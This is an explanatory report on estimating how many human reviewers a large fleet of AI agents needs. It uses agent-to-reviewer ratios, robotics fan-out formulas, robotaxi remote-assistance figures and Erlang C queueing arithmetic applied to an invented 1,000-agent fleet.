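# How many human reviewers a large fleet of AI agents needs

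## What human reviewers of AI agents do, and how many agents there are

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools to act, such as by sending messages, editing files or making payments. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices and write software. Agents make mistakes, so companies also ask people to check them. A company with 1,000 agents in operation (its fleet) has to decide how many people should do this. The number depends on what the checking involves, because "checking" can mean two different jobs that take different amounts of time and are often done by different people.

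### Agent reviews and event reviews

An agent review examines a whole agent: its purpose, permissions, test results and record so far. It happens before launch or at set intervals. Suppose a finance employee builds an agent that reads supplier invoices and prepares payments. Before the agent goes live, a reviewer asks whether it needs access to the bank account or only to the invoices, checks how it handled a batch of last year's invoices, and records who is responsible for it.

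An event review is a check of one action, output or transcript. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* gives an example from Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm. When an agent that handles shipping returns meets a return that does not fit its rules, a person looks at it and decides.

A reviewer is anyone whose job includes either kind of check and who has the authority to stop or correct the agent. For agent reviews, the reviewer is often the person in the business who wanted the agent. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* recommends a "human sponsor" for every agent, who reviews its permissions, confirms that the company still needs it and oversees changes to it. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, likewise advises companies to name a business owner for each one. Risk and security teams get involved when an agent has wider access.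 Microsoft lets its own employees build and share simple, low-risk agents, but puts more complex ones through an approval process before they can access potentially sensitive data.

People who know the work tend to do the event reviews. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that at the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. A large organisation can also employ dedicated safety reviewers, who only read transcripts and rule on actions.

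This makes hours of review a safer measure than the number of reviewers. If each of the 1,000 agents has its own sponsor, the company has 1,000 reviewers on paper but may get only a few hours of review a week from them in total.

### The quantities that set the workload

An invented fleet of 1,000 agents illustrates the terms. All its figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Each agent takes 100 actions per working day, so the fleet takes 100,000. The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that go to a person. At 1%, the fleet generates 1,000 event reviews a day. Handling time is the reviewer time that one review takes. At six minutes each, the event reviews take 100 hours a day, or 25,000 hours over a year of 250 working days. Each agent also gets one six-hour agent review a year, which adds 6,000 hours across the fleet.

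On these assumptions, most of the work comes from events, and that part is also less stable. If the escalation rate rises from 1% to 2%, the company needs another 25,000 hours of work a year, even if it adds no agents.

Few organisations would review every agent equally often. A risk score is a number that expresses how likely and how serious harm from an agent or an action is. A risk tier is a group of agents reviewed equally often and in the same depth. Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, a guide for companies adopting agents, suggests classifying agents by intended use and "blast radius", which is how far the damage from a failure could spread. In the invented fleet, 50 agents can move money or change customer records and are in the top tier. Another 250 are in the middle tier and 700 are in the bottom tier.

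The backlog consists of agents, running or waiting to launch, that have not had a review the organisation requires. If the invented company has only 3,000 of the 6,000 hours it needs for yearly agent reviews, it ends the year with a backlog of 500 agents.

### Why hiring closes only part of the gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, separate three things that discussions of staffing easily run together. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which takes in expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually happens. What matters in the end is the oversight gap:

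oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity limits what an organisation can achieve, but the formula does not include it. As Chan and colleagues stress, an organisation with enough capacity may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence.

Suppose the invented company hires 15 reviewers for eight hours a day. The plan provides 120 hours of review a day, enough to cover the 100 hours that event reviews require. If managers then move the reviewers to other work for half of each day to meet a product deadline, the company completes only 60 hours of review a day, 40 fewer than it needs.

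Even 60 may be too high. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, so an hour of clicking "approve" on unread items provides very little oversight. Leiva similarly complained to TechTarget that companies put a person in the loop but give them no authority to halt anything, or penalize them for doing so, so nobody does.

Hiring doesn't change the demand for supervision either. Demand rises when agents work faster, make more errors or take higher-stakes decisions, and it falls when they become more reliable. Chan and colleagues also warn that people can spend the time automation frees on more development instead of supervision, which may raise demand again.

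Chan and colleagues wrote about research and development at AI companies, so applying their scheme to invoice agents is an adaptation, though little in the definitions depends on the work being research. Some of their proposed measurements also apply. A list of what agents may do without human approval roughly indicates the demand for oversight, and time records show how many hours people spend on it. To measure capacity, an organisation can instruct an AI system to misbehave in a controlled test and count how often its checks catch the misbehaviour. The most direct measure of the gap is the share of finished outputs that have defects, broken down by how much oversight each output received. Of the oversight metrics they suggest to companies, Chan and colleagues expect this one to take the most effort.

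### How many agents ordinary companies have

Published counts of AI agents range from a dozen to six figures, partly because their sources count different things. Most of these counts come from companies that sell software for building, connecting or securing agents.

At the low end, Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* reports an average of 12 agents per organisation, based on an October and November 2025 survey of 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The projected growth would bring that to about 20 within two years. Salesforce counts as an agent any AI that can reason about goals, make decisions and carry out tasks on its own, and its examples include tools as simple as meeting schedulers. Jitterbit, another software vendor, reports an average of 28. According to Wolff's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, Jitterbit surveyed more than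 1,500 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil, and the average covers only organisations that had already deployed agents.

Companies that let employees build their own agents have far more. Async Agile's *The agentic enterprise will get worse before it gets better* gives a first-hand count from the consultancy Thoughtworks, which had close to 400 agents and about 500 active users within 50 days of opening an internal platform. At that ratio, a company would reach 1,000 agents with about 1,250 users. Landymore's *Oops*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that employees of the kidney-care company DaVita have created over 10,000 agents and that the 3,500 employees of the analytics company FICO create dozens more every day. These figures are for agents created, some of which may no longer run. Many may also be duplicates, a problem an executive at Magnum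 Ice Cream expects at his own company.

The survey averages are probably too low, because an IT leader can report only the agents that the IT department knows about. In *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, Sharma (2026), a partner at the accounting firm EY, writes that few enterprises can say how many agents have access to their financial systems.

The largest figures need the most care. Zenity reports that drug companies among the 50 largest US firms have found over 2,000 instances of agents shared across the organisation. It reports more than 150,000 for financial firms of that size, but that figure covers "resources tied to agents and automations", a much wider category than agents. Gartner (2026), an analyst firm, predicts that the average Global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is about a 10,000-fold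 increase in three years, and Gartner's announcement gives no method for the prediction.

Even an exact count of agents would not give the number of reviews. According to Lorica, DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. An inventory might list 80 agents for a single memo that the person responsible has to read.

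### How companies supervise the agents they run

The most detailed evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments. Among the 60 systems with data on how many steps an agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% run at most ten and 47% run fewer than five. Only 31 respondents said how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 23 (74%) named human checking and 16 (52%) named a language model that judges the output.

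Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human review. In some deployments, the model scores its confidence in each response, experts review the low-confidence cases, and people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Other teams limit what the agent can do. One team's agent can write bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system.

Stopping for a person every ten steps would create a heavy review load for a fleet. If every agent in the invented company did this, reviewers would face 10,000 events a day. At the assumed six minutes per event, that is 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people reviewing all day without a break. Frequent stops are practical in the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied because 92.5% of them serve human users, and an intervention can be as small as the user reading an answer and typing the next request, which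 doesn't require hiring a reviewer. Agents that work on their own overnight have no such user available.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, collected the data between April and November 2025, and warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on much more data, millions of interactions with agents that run on the company's own models. Cosmic, a software vendor that summarises the study, reports that 73% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appear to have a human in the loop, and that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible. A human in the loop may not check every call. The 0.8% figure is perhaps more useful for staffing, because in the invented fleet it would mean 800 irreversible actions a day, close to the 1,000 events already sent to people at the assumed escalation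 rate. But about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, and the figures for a fleet that makes payments could be quite different.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a more recent survey of VentureBeat readers and panel members, from August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allow some changes to live systems without human review, 24% are building towards it, and 42% expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future. That last figure was 20% in July. The size of the increase is somewhat doubtful, because companies rarely change their practice that much in a month and the two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups.

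In Plumb's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers within the past year. Organisations therefore still need event reviews after launch, even when they have done a careful agent review beforehand.

### Five ways to set the number

There seems to be no accepted standard for how many reviewers a fleet needs. Gartner's six steps for managing large numbers of agents include an inventory, permissions and monitoring, but no staffing figure. Microsoft wants every agent to have a sponsor but does not say how many agents one sponsor can look after. Chan and colleagues treat a mandatory minimum of human involvement in AI research as something policymakers may still have to decide.

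Organisations can choose among five approaches. The simplest is a fixed ratio, such as one reviewer for every 50 agents. An organisation can instead multiply the number of reviews by the time each one takes, and hire enough reviewers to cover the total. It can concentrate its reviewers on the few systems that could do serious harm and check the rest lightly. It can have AI monitors read the agents' activity first and mark what looks harmful or wrong, so that people see mainly what was marked. Or it can take the number of reviewers as given and limit the fleet to what they can handle.

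An organisation can combine these approaches. The invented company might have people check every payment its 50 top-tier agents make, have AI monitors do the first review of the other 950, base its staffing on the hours of human review that remain, and launch no new agents while the backlog is growing.

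## Staffing by a ratio of agents to people

With a fixed ratio, a company can set its staffing by dividing the number of agents by the number each reviewer covers. If the invented company chooses one reviewer for every 50 agents, its 1,000 agents need 20 reviewers, and adding 500 agents would require ten more. The company doesn't have to measure escalation rates or handling times first, which helps when a fleet is new and has no records.

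A ratio also fits the way companies already budget. *The Workforce Plan Needs a New Column*, an article on personnel planning, calls headcount a rough proxy for capacity that survived because finance departments could work with it, since each person has a manager, a pay band, a cost centre and a start date. The cost of an agent may be recorded as a software licence, a usage bill or the hours a manager spends checking its work, and may never appear in the staffing plan. With a ratio, a budget request for agents also includes the cost of reviewing their work, and an auditor can check compliance by counting agents and reviewers.

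The third attraction is that a named person is responsible for every agent. Each of the 20 reviewers has a list of 50 agents, so when an agent starts paying the wrong supplier, somebody knows it is their job to stop it. According to the same article, the accounting firm KPMG goes further and advises finance chiefs to name a human reviewer for every agent output. That advice would be hard to follow in the invented fleet. If each of its 100,000 daily actions counted as an output, each reviewer would be responsible for 5,000 a day, or one every six seconds.

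### Ratios that people have proposed

The phrase "human-agent ratio" comes from Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. Microsoft tells business leaders to ask how many agents each role or task needs, and how many people it takes to guide them. A company with too few agents per person misses potential savings, but if there are too many, people can no longer exercise judgement over what the agents do, and the company takes on business risk and may burn out its staff. Microsoft calls the right ratio "task-specific", so each company has to work out its own. Microsoft sells agents, and its report assumes that companies will want many of them. In the survey, 28% of managers were considering hiring people to lead mixed teams of humans and agents.

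Tunguz, a technology investor, writes that he can barely manage four agents at once, because they keep asking for clarification or permission and he loses track of which agent is doing what. He says very productive software engineers manage 10 to 15. They specify each task in detail, leave the agents to finish, and then review the results. They still throw away half of that work and restart it with better instructions.

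His numbers come from personal experience and conversations, and they describe people who direct agents all day. A reviewer who sees an agent only when something unusual happens could cover many more. The engineers who manage 15 agents write better instructions at the start than those who manage four, so each agent can run longer before it needs them again. Robotics researchers turned that relationship into a formula two decades ago.

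### The formula for one person and several robots

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", the time it can work usefully while nobody attends to it. They combined this with the effort each interaction takes to estimate how much of a person's attention one robot uses up. The number of robots that one person can operate at the same time is the "fan-out":

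fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of a person's attention. During those 27 minutes, the person can attend to nine other agents for three minutes each, which makes ten agents in total. Each agent takes three minutes out of every 30, or 10% of the person's time, so ten agents take all of it.

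By this formula, the ratio rises if agents run longer between interventions or if each intervention takes less time. If better instructions let an agent run for 57 minutes instead of 27, one person can supervise 20 agents. If the agent still runs for 27 minutes but the intervention takes one and a half minutes instead of three, perhaps because the agent's request is summarized more clearly, one person can supervise 19.

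Interaction effort is hard to measure directly because an observer can see when a person clicks a button, but not how long they spent working out what the robot was doing. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured fan-out and the time a robot stays active, then used their version of the equation to calculate interaction effort.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) developed the related idea of neglect tolerance, which connects a robot's autonomy and the design of its controls to its operator's free time. They measured it by giving people a second task to do while operating the robot. A company could similarly give reviewers other work for part of the day and record how much the agents' results decline.

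An agent that has stopped asking for help may be carrying on with a misunderstanding. The time an agent is left alone, as used in the formula, should therefore depend on how long the company can tolerate an error continuing, which may be much shorter than the time until the agent asks a question.

### What waiting and switching do to the ten

The figure of ten assumes that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. Real interruptions are irregular, and Tunguz's took anywhere from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. When two agents need help at the same time, one waits, and at other times the person has nothing to do.

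Standard queueing arithmetic can estimate this effect. If one person looks after ten agents, and the working and help times vary at random around their averages of 27 and three minutes (following exponential distributions), each agent waits about six minutes for every three minutes of help. The agents then spend 75% of their time working, compared with 90% on the perfect timetable, even though the person is idle for 17% of the day.

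Switching between tasks makes this worse. Before helping an agent, the person has to remember or reread what it was doing. If that takes one minute, each intervention lasts four minutes and the formula gives 7.75 agents, or seven in practice. If the company keeps the ratio at ten, the average wait doubles to 12 minutes.

| Agents per person | Minutes per intervention | Average wait for help | Agents' time spent working | Person's time spent helping |
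|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 minutes | 75% | 83% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 minutes | 82% | 64% |
| 10 | 4 (one of them for switching) | 12 minutes | 63% | 93% |
| 7 | 4 (one of them for switching) | 6 minutes | 74% | 77% |

These values were calculated for an invented case and would change with different assumptions about the randomness. But fan-out gives an upper limit on the number of agents per person, and a company that staffs at that limit should expect queues.

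Queues do more harm when agents keep working while they wait for review. An agent that stops to ask permission for a refund does little harm beyond making the customer wait, but one that keeps making payments while a reviewer checks earlier ones can repeat the same mistake throughout the wait. A company might accept ten agents per person and a 12-minute delay for refund requests, but for payments it would need a much lower ratio or a rule that the agent stops until the review is done.

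### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Driverless vehicles provide a real fleet for comparison. When a vehicle meets something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can ask a person in a remote centre for advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares this to the help a dispatcher gives a human truck driver. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

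Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice Not Control*. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. Assistants don't monitor particular vehicles, according to a letter to Senator Edward Markey from Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a shared pool to wait for the next one. The vehicle resolves most of its questions before the assistant replies. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as "overseeing" the robotaxis, which suggests more monitoring than they do.

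The ratio also depends on whether the company counts the people on duty or everyone it employs to fill those posts. Waymo's 70 are the people on duty at one moment, and the service runs day and night. Keeping 70 posts filled takes 11,760 hours a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. By that estimate, there are about ten vehicles for each assistant on the payroll. If the invented company's agents ran all night, it would need about 84 employees to keep twenty reviewers on duty around the clock.

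A ratio of 43 doesn't show how busy the assistants are, because nobody outside the companies knows how often the vehicles request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose this. Waymo's other figures, which include more than 400,000 trips a week, put a rough upper limit on the workload. Its assistants spend less than two minutes on duty per trip on average, including time spent waiting for requests.

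Waymo doesn't seem to set its own staffing by a fixed ratio. McNamara writes that the company tracks requests by city and time of day, along with trip and mileage projections, to make sure it has enough assistants. Requests per mile have fallen as the driving software has improved, and Waymo expects staffing to change accordingly. The type of request can also change. Motional told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. A ratio that suited the earlier mix could be wrong for the present one even if the number of requests stayed the same. Waymo's fleet has also grown since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles, so the figure of 43 is already out of date.

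Companies running office agents should be cautious about adopting such a high ratio. The vehicles detect many of their own problems, send short questions, can reject bad advice and can usually stop safely. An agent that has misread a contract may do none of this. Even the vehicles can act on a wrong answer. The senator's office cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

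### Agent counts at the AI companies

The companies that develop the most advanced AI run far larger fleets than most of their customers do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the figures that these companies have published. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

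Anthropic's figure counts the agents running at the same moment, while OpenAI's measures how much agents work, so it rises when the same agents run for longer. Neither figure gives a company the staffing ratio it would need to plan its reviews, because the people in the comparison mostly do research and spend only part of their time checking agents.

Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic estimate that sessions with its Claude models are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. People may leave sessions open while they do something else, since an idle session uses few resources. The idle time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a supervisor is badly overloaded, as the robot formula would suggest. But a count of open sessions would greatly overstate how much work there is to review.

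Pistillo and colleagues distrust any ratio between humans and AI, and expect such ratios to become inflated as agents get faster and use more computing power. Their example is a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, and these generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text full-time. At one reviewer per 50 agents, the project would have needed 200 reviewers, each with around 20 years of reading. In a case like this, the number of agents is almost no guide to the amount of review work. It would be better to start by asking which parts a person has to check, given that a machine had already verified the proof.

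### Unequal agents

A single ratio can go wrong because it assumes that an agent that drafts meeting notes creates as much work for reviewers as one that pays suppliers. For example, assume that half of the invented fleet's 100 daily hours of event reviews come from its 50 high-risk agents, which handle payments and customer records, and the other half from the remaining 950 agents.

At one reviewer per 50 agents, the 50 high-risk agents get one person, who has eight hours for 50 hours of work. The other 950 agents get 19 people, who have 152 hours for another 50 hours of work. The company employs enough reviewers overall, with 160 hours for 100 hours of event reviews, but leaves most of the payments unchecked.

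Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight*, written for heads of personnel, proposes replacing headcount with a "span of complexity" that covers how many agents a team runs, how autonomous they are and how closely their output affects business risk. A manager with eight employees may be responsible for dozens of systems if each employee relies on several autonomous agents, even though the manager's load looks light on an organisation chart. Gartner warns that companies that widen managers' responsibilities without considering this complexity could face operational failures and will probably have to rehire middle managers.

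Gartner's three factors describe the problem better than a headcount does, but they are hard to use for staffing. Gartner offers no formula for combining them, so two managers could audit the same team and reach different numbers. A company deciding whether to hire 15 people or 30 still has to convert complexity into hours.

A ratio can work well within a class of similar agents, so defenders of ratios can reply that the fault lies in using one ratio for the whole fleet. The robot research mostly assumed similar robots. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, studied teams of identical robots with independent tasks and noted that mixed teams would raise additional issues. In the invented fleet, one reviewer per eight high-risk agents and one per 152 others would provide exactly enough reviewers for the event reviews, with no allowance for breaks, queues or agent reviews. But the company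 has to count and time reviews to find those ratios, so the ratios are shorthand for a workload calculation.

The ratio is still a useful shorthand because a manager who wants to launch 16 more payment agents can see at once that this means two more reviewers. Managers need to remeasure it regularly, though. Waymo's experience suggests that the demand for help can fall considerably as a system improves, and it could rise if agents take on harder tasks.

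Independent failures are harder to assume for AI agents than for robots in separate places, because similar agents can fail together. Suppose 400 identical invoice agents each escalate one case a day, each case takes six minutes to review, and the company employs five reviewers to cover the 40 hours of work. If an update to the model behind all 400 agents triples their escalations, the reviewers will have 120 hours of work the next morning, even though there is still one reviewer for every 80 agents.

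## Staffing from measured workload

The alternative to a ratio is to count the reviews a fleet produces, time them, and hire enough people to do them. The count starts with the escalation rate, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents that write software, warns that this percentage does not define an operating policy unless the company also knows how many cases to expect for human review.

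Average handling time understates the workload when reviewers approve items without reading them. Suppose reviewers approve half of the items unread in ten seconds each and spend five minutes and 50 seconds on each of the others. The average is three minutes, but it would nearly double if they read everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends recording how long reviewers take to obtain the evidence, where they stop checking, and how often they approve something without opening the evidence. It gives no standard review time, because none applies everywhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds other measurements, including the age of the items in the queue, approvals per hour, and how often reviewers overrule the agent.

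The full calculation for the invented fleet of 1,000 agents needs more detailed assumptions than the round ones used so far. A real company would use its own records instead.

### Agent reviews

Agent reviews are the easier half, because a company can schedule them months ahead. The yearly hours for each risk tier are:

hours per year = number of agents × reviews per agent per year × hours per review

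| Risk tier | Agents | Reviews per agent per year | Hours per review | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 1 | 2 | 1,600 |
| Medium | 150 | 2 | 8 | 2,400 |
| High | 50 | 4 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 12,000 |

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year (250 days of eight hours), but holidays, sickness, training and meetings take up part of that. The invented company assumes 1,200 productive hours per reviewer, so it needs ten reviewers for the 12,000 hours. If it had divided by 2,000 instead, it would have hired six people, who would finish 7,200 hours of reviews and leave 4,800 undone.

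By the same figures, one reviewer can cover 600 low-risk agents at two hours each per year, 75 medium-risk agents at 16 hours each, or seven or eight high-risk agents at 160 hours each. The 50 high-risk agents account for two-thirds of all the hours.

### Event reviews

Each of the 1,000 agents in the invented fleet takes 200 actions a day and escalates 0.5% of them, so the fleet sends 1,000 actions a day to human reviewers. At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours of staff time a day. The escalated actions arrive over a ten-hour day, at an average of 100 an hour.

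To turn this into a number of people, the company needs the offered load, which is the number of reviewers that the work keeps busy on average:

offered load = reviews arriving per hour × handling time in hours = 100 × 0.05 = 5

The company needs more than five people on duty. Five people could do 50 hours of reviews in ten hours only if none of them were ever without work. Escalations arrive every 36 seconds on average, but there are 15 in some quarter-hours and 35 in others. Reviewers with nothing to do in a quiet quarter-hour cannot save that time for the next busy one, so a queue builds up. By a rough estimate, five reviewers who start the morning with no queue would end the first day with about 35 reviews still waiting. If those carry over, the queue will on average keep getting longer.

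### The Erlang C formula

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how to calculate such queues for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. His formula, now known as Erlang C, gives the probability that a new arrival has to wait because everyone is busy. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, a survey of the mathematics, give it in this form (with different letters):

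$$C(s,a)=\frac{\dfrac{a^s}{s!}}{\left(1-\dfrac{a}{s}\right)\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^s}{s!}}$$

Here *s* is the number of reviewers on duty and *a* is the offered load. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction *a*/*s* is the occupancy, the share of on-duty time that reviewers spend reviewing. The formula works only when *s* is larger than *a*. With five reviewers and a load of five, occupancy is 100% and the queue never settles at a stable length.

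For six reviewers, 5⁶/6! is 21.70, and the sum of the terms from *k* = 0 to *k* = 5 is 91.42. Occupancy is five-sixths, so the formula multiplies the sum by the remaining one-sixth, which gives 15.24. The share of reviews that wait is 21.70 ÷ (15.24 + 21.70), or 59%.

The average wait follows from the same result:

average wait = C × handling time ÷ (s − a)

| Reviewers on duty | Reviews that wait | Average wait | Reviews that wait over five minutes | Occupancy |
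|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 1 min 46 s | 11% | 83% |
| 7 | 32% | 29 s | 1.2% | 71% |
| 8 | 17% | 10 s | 0.1% | 63% |

With five reviewers the queue keeps growing, while with six it stays short. Adding a seventh nearly halves the share of reviews that wait and cuts the average wait by almost three-quarters, and an eighth would help less.

### How long a review can wait

Whether six people on duty are enough depends on what happens to an action while it waits. An average wait of under two minutes is harmless for a draft email. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, applies Erlang C to escalations and compares the expected wait with the time in which the company can still reverse the action. If the wait is longer, the company must add reviewers, escalate fewer actions, block that type of action altogether, or refuse it by default. *SARC* requires the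 system to refuse any action that no reviewer can reach in time.

Suppose the invented company can recall a payment for five minutes, and its agents pay first and escalate afterwards. Six reviewers easily pass *SARC*'s test on the average wait, but 11% of reviews still start too late to recall the payment. If all 1,000 daily reviews were of this kind, about 110 would start too late with six reviewers and about 12 with seven. The company would do better to limit the share of late reviews than the average wait.

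Another way to choose the number of reviewers is to add the cost of staff to the cost of delay and find the lowest total, as van Leeuwaarden and colleagues describe. In the invented fleet, an average of 2.9 reviews are waiting with six reviewers on duty, 0.8 with seven and 0.3 with eight. The seventh reviewer therefore shortens the queue by about two reviews, and the eighth by only about half a review. Seven is the cheapest number if an hour's delay to one review costs the company between roughly half and twice as much as an hour of a reviewer's time. This assumes that each hour of delay costs the same. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that pass difficult tasks to experts, allows the cost to rise faster as the queue gets longer, for example because customers start to leave. That would favour more reviewers.

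*SARC* also argues that a company cannot set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. A compliance team might lower the threshold for escalating payments from $1,000 to $500. If this raised the offered load from five to seven, the queue for the seven reviewers on duty would grow without limit, as it would have for five reviewers before the change.

### From seven posts to 24 reviewers

The invented company chooses seven posts, each of which somebody must fill for the whole ten-hour day. That makes 70 hours of duty a day. One person can spend about five hours a day on this work, and the rest of the working day goes on breaks, handovers, training and notes. Seven posts therefore need 14 people:

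event reviewers = posts × hours open per day ÷ duty hours per person per day = 7 × 10 ÷ 5 = 14

The ten people who do agent reviews and the 14 event reviewers make a total of 24, or one reviewer for about every 42 agents. The ratio of one reviewer per 50 agents gave 20, four too few on these assumptions. The total of 24 also assumes that all 14 event reviewers work every day. Staffing the seven posts over 250 days takes 17,500 hours. At 1,200 hours per person, that is 14.6 people, so holiday cover would probably require one more reviewer.

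The queue stays short because reviewers fill only 50 of their 70 hours on duty, though a finance department may object to the other 20. Reviewers can use some of that time for work they can drop immediately, such as the two-hour reviews of low-risk agents. Those reviews total 1,600 hours a year, so the company would need at most one fewer agent reviewer. A 40-hour review of a payment agent would be much harder to do in gaps of a few minutes.

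### Why twice the work needs less than twice the people

If the escalation rate in the invented fleet doubles to 1%, the offered load rises from five to ten. With 13 posts, one fewer than double the original seven, 29% of reviews wait, a slightly smaller share than before.

| Offered load | Posts | Posts above the load | Reviews that wait | Average wait | Occupancy | Event reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
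| 5 | 7 | 2 | 32% | 29 s | 71% | 14 |
| 10 | 13 | 3 | 29% | 17 s | 77% | 26 |
| 20 | 24 | 4 | 30% | 13 s | 83% | 48 |

The saving comes from pooling reviewers. Suppose two departments each have a load of five and employ seven reviewers. Sometimes one department has a queue while a reviewer in the other has nothing to do. In a single team, the free reviewer would take the next case. Combining the 14 posts would reduce the share of reviews that wait from 32% to 17%. Alternatively, the combined team could give up one post and keep about the same service as before.

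The size of the buffer follows a simple rule. When escalations arrive independently, the number of reviews in progress varies around its average by about the square root of the load. A load of 20 is four times a load of five, but its typical variation is only twice as large (4.5 compared with 2.2). The square-root staffing rule sets the buffer accordingly:

$$s = a + \beta\sqrt{a}$$

The company chooses β (beta) according to how much waiting it will accept. For seven posts and a load of five, β is about 0.9. With the same β, the rule gives 12.8 posts for a load of ten and 24 for a load of 20. If the company wanted only 10% of reviews to wait, β would be about 1.4, and a load of five would need nine posts. *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017) traces the study of this kind of staffing to Erlang and credits Halfin and Whitt with the formal theory. The theory concerns very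 large systems, but van Leeuwaarden and colleagues found that the rule came within one server of the exact answer even for small loads.

Pooling works only if every reviewer can handle every case. *Operating Imperfect AI* assumes a team of interchangeable experts, but accountants may not be able to judge a change to a customer's medical record. Suppose the invented company splits its event reviews among five specialist desks, each with a load of one. Each desk needs two people on duty to keep the share of reviews that wait at about a third. The company then has ten posts to fill, which takes 20 people, while a single pool could do the same work with 14. Training reviewers to cover two or three specialities might therefore be cheaper than hiring more.

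### The inputs that matter most

Some assumptions matter much more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with results rounded up to whole people. Where the event load changes, the number of posts is set to keep the share of reviews that wait at about a third or less.

| Change | Agent reviewers | Event reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 24 |
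| Escalation rate doubles to 1% | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Escalation rate halves to 0.25% | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| High-risk agent reviews take 80 hours, not 40 | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| Low-risk agent reviews take 4 hours, not 2 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Each person has a fifth less time for reviews | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| One more post for event reviews | 10 | 16 | 26 |

The escalation rate, the number of actions per agent and the handling time of event reviews have the largest effect on staffing, because the load is the product of all three. A half-point error in the escalation rate changes the number of people needed by 12, while the choice between seven and eight posts changes it by only two. The time each person actually has for reviews is also worth checking carefully, since it affects both halves of the calculation.

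A measured escalation rate can go out of date. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams in which agents send some of their work to people. In the simulation, escalations per completed item rise as technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder) builds up, and escalations that people do not resolve in one work period carry over into the next. The rising rate is an assumption of the model, not a measurement from real teams. But it seems plausible for other work too, for example if agents that handle invoices rely on supplier records that nobody updates.

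The three-minute handling time may also leave out work that comes back. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation in which AI drafts cost almost no human time but people have to check them, and errors that slip through may return to the same people as complaints or repairs. The attention each task takes is therefore:

time per task = checking time + share that comes back × time to put it right

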